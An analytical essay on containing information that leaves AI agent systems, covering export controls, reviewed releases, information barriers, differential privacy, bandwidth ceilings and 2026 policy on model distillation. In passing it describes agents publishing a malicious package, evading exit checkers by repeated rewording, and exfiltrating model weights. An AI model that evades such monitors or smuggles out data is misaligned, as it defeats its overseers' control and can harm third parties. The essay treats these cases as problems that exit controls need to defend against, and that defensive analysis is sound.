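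In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers tried to auction hacking tools it said it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. It attracted few bids, and in April 2017 it published several of the tools for free, including EternalBlue, which could break into Windows computers. A month later, attackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom. The victims paid about $140,000 in total. The British government later estimated that the attack had cost the National Health Service alone £92 million.

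Anyone could follow the ransom payments on Bitcoin's public ledger, but someone who judged the attack by those payments would have thought it a minor crime. The tool had already been free to download for a month when the first ransom arrived.

### The main channel for each purpose

These arguments conflict less than they seem to because each concerns a different kind of loss. An operator that wants to prevent a financial crisis has to worry about debts, whether or not outsiders also copy useful programs. If the goal is to contain a dangerous capability, even a single copy getting out is a concern, however small its share of the total value that leaves.

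| Purpose | Channel that matters most | What a payment monitor catches | What it misses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stability | Loans, deposits and promises to redeem credits | Credits outstanding, conversions and registered debts | Private promises, trades settled elsewhere and strategies that many firms share | Strong for human economies, very thin for agents |
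| Ownership of returns | Copies, training on outputs and know-how that agents carry out | Sales and licence fees, often at a price far below the value | Free copies, and later income in someone else's accounts | Good that innovators keep a small share, weak on how much leaves unpaid |
| Containment of dangerous capability | Direct transfer of model weights, attack tools or instructions | Some purchases of servers, accounts and access to models | Free publication and direct use | Documented incidents, but no estimate of how often they occur |

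The unpaid channels are secondary for financial stability, so the monetary perimeter targets the right channel, provided that it also covers debts that agents settle outside the pilot.

The answer for ownership is less certain. Research on spillovers suggests that unpaid channels carry more value than the innovating firm keeps, but nobody has compared them with paid channels in an agent economy. The answer also depends on whose returns the operator is protecting. An owner that paid for six months of experiments has a reason to want licence fees, while a city that funded the pilot may welcome copying.

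Unpaid channels are very likely the main ones for containment, although the evidence is a few cases rather than a measured rate. Containment is meant to prevent harm, which total value doesn't measure. Suppose a sealed laboratory for cybersecurity agents exports $10 million of useful bug fixes in a year, all paid for, and one agent posts a working attack on hospital software to a public website. The attack might cause most of the harm without appearing in the laboratory's recorded exports.

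Payments can provide clues about a transfer, because an agent that rents a server may be preparing to send something out. But a dangerous transfer may involve no purchase, as with the malicious package that Mythos 5 published.

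## Boundaries that check information instead of payments

Mythos 5 paid nothing to publish its malicious package, so only a rule on the upload itself could have stopped it. Export law, secure research environments, insider-dealing law and differential privacy all restrict information whether or not money changes hands. They differ in what triggers the restriction and who checks, and the operator of an agent economy could learn from how each one fails.

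### Know-how as an export

The US Export Administration Regulations cover technology as well as goods. They define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and they restrict it when the item is sensitive, such as an advanced chip. An engineer can export technology by email or telephone, or without anything leaving the country. If she shows controlled source code to a colleague in Ohio who is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the regulations treat this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export.

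The exporter first checks the information against a government list. If the list requires a licence for the destination country, the exporter applies to the Commerce Department, and the agencies involved have up to 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so firms also pay to track who can open which files.

Enforcement does not depend on a sale. J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year sentence in 2009 under the separate rules for military technology. He had let graduate students from China and Iran work with data from an Air Force drone project.

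Export controls fail when an exporter doesn't recognise that something is on the control list, and they exempt most information that anyone can obtain. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software but not of printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code and shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

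Regulators have also tried to control AI models this way. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download. In May the department said it would rescind the rule.

An agent has no citizenship, so the delivery pilot could copy the deemed-export rule only by checking which people and firms can read the agent's output. These include its owner, its users and perhaps the company that hosts its memory.

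### Results that wait for a reader

Secure research environments let approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as tax returns or hospital files, on machines from which they can't copy anything themselves. When a researcher asks to take out a table or graph, a trained member of staff checks it first, and some services require a second person to check it too.

European guidelines from 2010 give these readers rules of thumb. For example, each cell of a table should describe at least ten people or firms, and no single firm should account for more than half of a total. The readers spend less time on results that rarely identify anyone, such as the coefficients of a large statistical model.

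A table can pass these tests and still reveal one person's data when combined with another table. Suppose one table puts the average salary of 50 employees at £30,000, and a later one puts the average for 49 of them at £29,000. Both describe far more than ten people, but subtracting the total pay of the 49 from that of the 50 shows that the remaining employee earns £79,000. To prevent this, the reader has to remember or look up what has already been released.

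Researchers typically wait a few working days for a decision. Reliable error rates for the readers are hard to find, partly because nobody learns about a missed disclosure unless someone exploits it. An operator could measure its own rate by adding results it knows are unsafe to the queue and counting how many the readers approve.

### Inside information

Financial regulation has governed some information for decades. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation defines inside information as information that is precise, not yet public and likely to significantly affect the price of a security. Someone who has it may not trade on it, and may disclose it only in the normal course of work. A banker who tells a friend about a coming takeover can break the law even if the friend pays nothing and never buys a share.

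US law comes closer to requiring a payment. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), an analyst had learned from a former insurance executive that the executive's old company was a fraud. He told clients, who sold their shares before the news came out. The Supreme Court cleared him because his source had gained no personal benefit from the tip, but it said a gift of information to a relative or friend could count as a benefit.

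Banks also try to keep inside information from reaching the wrong employees. A bank that advises on a takeover in one department and trades shares in another puts an information barrier between them, with separate files and compliance staff who decide who may cross it. EU rules require insider lists, which record who had access to the information and when they got it. The barrier prevents some useful conversations between the departments, and the bank has to pay the compliance staff.

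These rules often fail. Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš estimate in *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?* that insiders trade before about one in five mergers and takeovers. Regulators usually discover insider dealing through suspicious trades. That would not help the pilot's operator, because a carrier can use a leaked routine without trading anything.

Software can enforce a barrier more strictly than an office can. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which no process that can read private data may also send it. When a step in a plan opens private source code, that step and all later ones lose network access. If the system can neither undo an action's effects nor confine them in advance, it sends the action to a reviewer, and sometimes to a person.

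The system still lets agents take some irreversible actions without asking. If a person lets an agent send files to a particular repository, that permission limits where the files go but doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them. The system can restore an agent's files to an earlier state, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot recall what has already left the machine.

### A numerical limit on disclosure

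Differential privacy replaces the reader with a calculation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Take any two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one person's record. A procedure *A* that publishes results is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *O*,

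*P[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O].*

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result. At *ε* = 0, no one's record can change these chances, so the results can't depend on the data. As *ε* grows, the results can be more accurate but can also reveal more about each person.

For a count, such as how many households order frozen food, software can meet the definition by adding random noise with a standard deviation of √2/*ε*. The third column below shows how sure an observer can become that someone's record is in the database, starting from even odds and knowing every other record.

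| *ε* | Largest ratio, *e^ε* | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 14 households |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 1.4 households |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.3 households |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.1 households |

Every answer computed from the protected data uses up some of a fixed budget. If the software answers twenty questions at *ε* = 0.1 each, the combined guarantee is *ε* = 2, which allows 88% certainty. Unlike a human reader, the software automatically keeps track of earlier releases, so subtracting one table from another can't break the guarantee. When the budget runs out, the software has to stop answering.

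The method makes results less accurate, and an organisation that needs accuracy may set the budget so high that the guarantee means little. The US Census Bureau chose an *ε* of 19.61, under a slightly looser version of the definition, for the 2020 population tables used to draw voting districts. That value allows a ratio of more than 300 million, though this is a worst case and the real protection is probably much better.

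A more basic limit for the pilot's operator is that differential privacy protects individual records but lets general facts out. A study showing that smoking causes cancer can raise a smoker's insurance premium whether or not he took part in it. Similarly, the pilot's software could hide whether a particular household ordered frozen food. But the rule that vans should wait seven minutes on weekdays comes from thousands of orders, so noise large enough to hide one household would barely change the rule that leaves the pilot.

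### A ceiling on bits

An operator can also limit how much information leaves without reading any of it. Let *S* be a secret and *M* a message. *H(M)*, the entropy of the message, measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about the message before it arrives. *I(S;M)* is the part of that uncertainty that the secret accounts for, and so the amount the message reveals about the secret. Then

*I(S;M) = H(M) − H(M|S) ≤ H(M) ≤ L,*

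where *L* is the average length of the encoded message in bits. The first inequality holds because *H(M|S)*, the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the secret, can't be negative. The second comes from Claude Shannon's work on coding. It assumes that the recipient can tell where each message ends, and that *M* includes everything the recipient can observe. An agent that sends the same file at 9:00 or 9:01, depending on the secret, reveals a bit that the file's length doesn't count.

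This ceiling works well for very large secrets. If the pilot lets out one megabyte a day, a 60-gigabyte file of model weights would take 60,000 days, or about 164 years, to leave. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would still leave a thief needing 41 years. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits of this kind on traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights.

The same allowance would let about 200 median-sized skill files out every day. Some valuable secrets are far smaller. If waiting times are whole minutes from 0 to 15, the pilot's two waiting times fit in eight bits. A wallet's twelve-word seed phrase takes 132 bits, less than a short sentence of ordinary text. The investor's yes-or-no answer in the earlier example was a single bit worth $50 million.

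The ceiling counts how many possibilities a message can distinguish, while value depends on what the recipient stands to gain by distinguishing them. An operator who knew the stakes could connect the two. If no action's payoff can vary by more than *R* dollars, then a result called Pinsker's inequality implies that the value of the message, *V*, satisfies

*V ≤ R √(I(S;M) · ln 2 / 2).*

The investment could gain or lose $100 million, so *R* is $200 million and one bit could be worth at most about $118 million. The pilot's *R* would be about as hard for the operator to learn as the outsiders' gains.

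### Rules for the delivery pilot

To combine these methods, an operator could first list the kinds of artifact its agents produce and then set a rule for each kind. Export lists fail when something new appears, so the operator should hold any artifact that fits no category until someone has classified it.

| Artifact | Rule | Check at exit | Delay or loss of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and statistics | Release after review | Look for small groups and overlap with earlier releases | Publish totals by district |
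| Software | Release only versions that a reviewer has run | Run in isolation, and search for passwords and unexpected connections | Offer it as a service before releasing the code |
| Skill files and playbooks | Remove customers' details and anything marked secret | Read in full | Give the principle without the exact settings |
| Schedules sold to carriers | Set a limit for each customer | Look for patterns across requests and linked accounts | Omit explanations |
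| Prices | Publish on a fixed timetable | Check the timetable once | Publish hourly averages a day late |
| Trajectories and model weights | Keep inside unless two people approve | Compare outgoing traffic with a daily limit | Release a summary |

The exit check needs to cover exactly what leaves. Otherwise, an agent could show a reviewer a harmless program and upload a slightly different one. In L3M, a person's approval of a build file covers only the exact bytes they read, and any later edit cancels it. The pilot could apply the same rule to every outgoing program.

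Delay works well when information loses value quickly. The taxi company that sent ten cars to the stadium needed the price of charging slots within minutes. A day-old hourly average would have been useless to the company but good enough for a city planner deciding where to build chargers. Delay works much less well for the waiting rule, because the rule will probably still save fuel next year.

The operator should also record which agents and data produced each artifact, who approved it and who received it, much as banks keep insider lists. These records could help the operator warn recipients about a fault or show that a rival's program came from the pilot.

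Such records become less useful once a copy has changed hands a few times. In a joint November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party pointed out that a firm can download an AI model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They concluded that tracing those copies is far harder than locating equipment. Likewise, translating the scheduling program into another programming language would remove any label in the code, and the operator would know only who received the first copy.

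### Seventy thousand items

Human readers can't keep up with agents. The OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each,

*70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,170 hours,*

which is a full working week for 29 people. Requiring a second reader would double that. A minute is also too short for many artifacts. A median skill file has about 800 words, so at 240 words a minute, reading 70,000 of them would take nearly 3,900 hours.

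Most of those messages stayed among the agents, and a boundary needs to check only the messages that cross it. But an agent that talks to customers all day could still send thousands of messages across it. Tomašev and colleagues doubted for this reason that human checking would work.

Software could read everything and pass the doubtful items to people. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 items should stay inside, and a program catches 95% of these and wrongly holds 2% of the others. It would hold about 1,465 items, which people could review in roughly 24 hours at a minute each. More than 95% of the held items would be harmless, and three or four of the 70 would get out.

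Real checkers may do worse. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for private facts in agents' posts, their own checks found disclosures in 1.7% of the posts it had cleared. At that rate, 70,000 cleared items would include about 1,200 missed disclosures. Most would probably be trivial, like an owner's occupation, but the operator wouldn't know which ones mattered.

An agent that can resubmit can also keep rewording a forbidden item until it passes. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of passing, the agent has about a 51% chance of getting the item out within 14 attempts. The operator should therefore limit resubmissions and treat repeated rejections as a warning. Withholding the checker's reasons from the agent would also help, but honest agents then couldn't use them to correct their mistakes.

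Better checkers would reduce these errors, but they can't remove the conflict between containing value and using it. A result is useful to outsiders because it changes what they do, so an operator that wants other cities to save fuel has to release the information that saves it. If it publishes only the statement that waiting reduces mileage, carriers learn that a better routine exists but still have to find it. Publishing the waiting times as well lets carriers save fuel immediately, but leaves the pilot with no secret to sell. As a compromise, the operator can keep the routine on a server and sell schedules, but customers can train their own models on the schedules.

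The operator can still choose who gets the result, how soon and in how much detail. The right choice depends on what the result is for, so a checker that has only a list of forbidden words can't make it for the operator.

### Governments respond to distillation

Governments faced a similar choice in 2026 over the distillation of commercial AI models, where the information often left through paid accounts. In a memorandum signed on 23 April, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models.

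The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* quotes the memorandum's four commitments. The administration would tell AI companies about the actors and their tactics, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. In the memorandum, the administration accepted ordinary distillation as a way to make smaller models and conceded that copied models may not match the originals' full performance, even if they look competitive on some benchmarks.

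None of this created a penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that the government should add specific accountability mechanisms and address the distillers' access to advanced chips. In June, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect American models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

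A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the accusations groundless, and China's embassy in Washington said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The embassy added that China attaches great importance to intellectual property rights.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their activity. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They called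 DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or grouped activity from different periods under one date range. Either way, the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

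The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that American companies watch for suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers and share intelligence with other providers. Some warning signs, such as a new subscription that immediately reaches its maximum usage, come from billing records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can limit the depth of reasoning in their answers or quietly send suspects to a weaker model. These measures resemble the pilot's option of reducing detail, but a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why.

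Sharing intelligence can conflict with other rules about information. Competing AI companies are unsure what antitrust law lets them tell each other, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It recommends guidance like the statement US agencies issued in 2014, which said antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

Privacy promises cause a similar difficulty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, noted in June that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts. A distiller that spreads its requests over several clouds may therefore leave each provider with too little evidence to notice a campaign. Removing the promise would make distillation easier to detect, but it would also expose honest customers' secrets to the model companies.

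### A bill that ignores the bill

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in Congress on 15 April, could penalise a company for a "model extraction attack" even if it had paid full price for every answer. The bill defines such an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false credentials or break terms that specifically forbid such training.

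As introduced, the bill would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to assess which foreign entities had carried out attacks. The agencies could infer a customer's purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of its requests. The State Department would publish a list of attackers. Other officials would vote on whether to add companies to the Entity List, whose members can receive many American goods and technologies only under licence. The president could also freeze the companies' US assets.

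The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to the legislation-tracking site The Lobby. The bill was evidently not yet law on 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

Lawmakers have made more progress with chips, which distillers need to train their student models. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach three bills to the annual defence package, aimed at limiting China's access to advanced chips or the equipment to make them. According to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, some shipments to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies have also required a licence since 19 November.

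It isn't clear how much an Entity List designation would achieve. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no company had been added over distillation by October. But Zhipu was already on the list, and the House Homeland Security Committee report says that NIST, the US standards agency, identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude during the same summer. The designation may have slowed Zhipu down, but it evidently did not stop it from getting American models' outputs.

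### The cost to open research

Rules like these could also hinder open research. The bill endorses authorised training as a legitimate research method, but lets each model's owner decide what to authorise. It covers any foreign person who extracts capabilities without permission, wherever they live. A doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on a commercial model's answers to study how hidden traits spread could be covered if the terms of use forbade training. Sanctions would be optional, and officials would have little reason to pursue such a student, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the project.

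A strict ban on distillation would be a loss, because much of what outsiders know about distillation comes from people who tried it. Zhang and colleagues had to copy a model's reasoning to show that hiding reasoning traces doesn't prevent copying. Under such a ban, the companies that sell the models would be the main source of evidence about how well their own defences work.

Governments have tried to keep export law from restricting open science. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it when national security requires control. The Export Administration Regulations exempt research if the scientists intend to publish it and have not agreed to any restrictions on it. Courts and officials still have to decide which research qualifies. In 2012, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence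 before publishing experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. He got it and the paper appeared that June, but the case showed that a journal article can count as an export.

A rule for distillation could exempt small studies. A threshold of a million exchanges would spare most academic work, such as a project that uses 10,000 answers, and still cover the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. But distillers could keep each account below the threshold, so the agencies would have to link the accounts before they could apply the rule. For attack tools, even a low threshold would allow too much, because a few pages of working instructions may be all a recipient needs.
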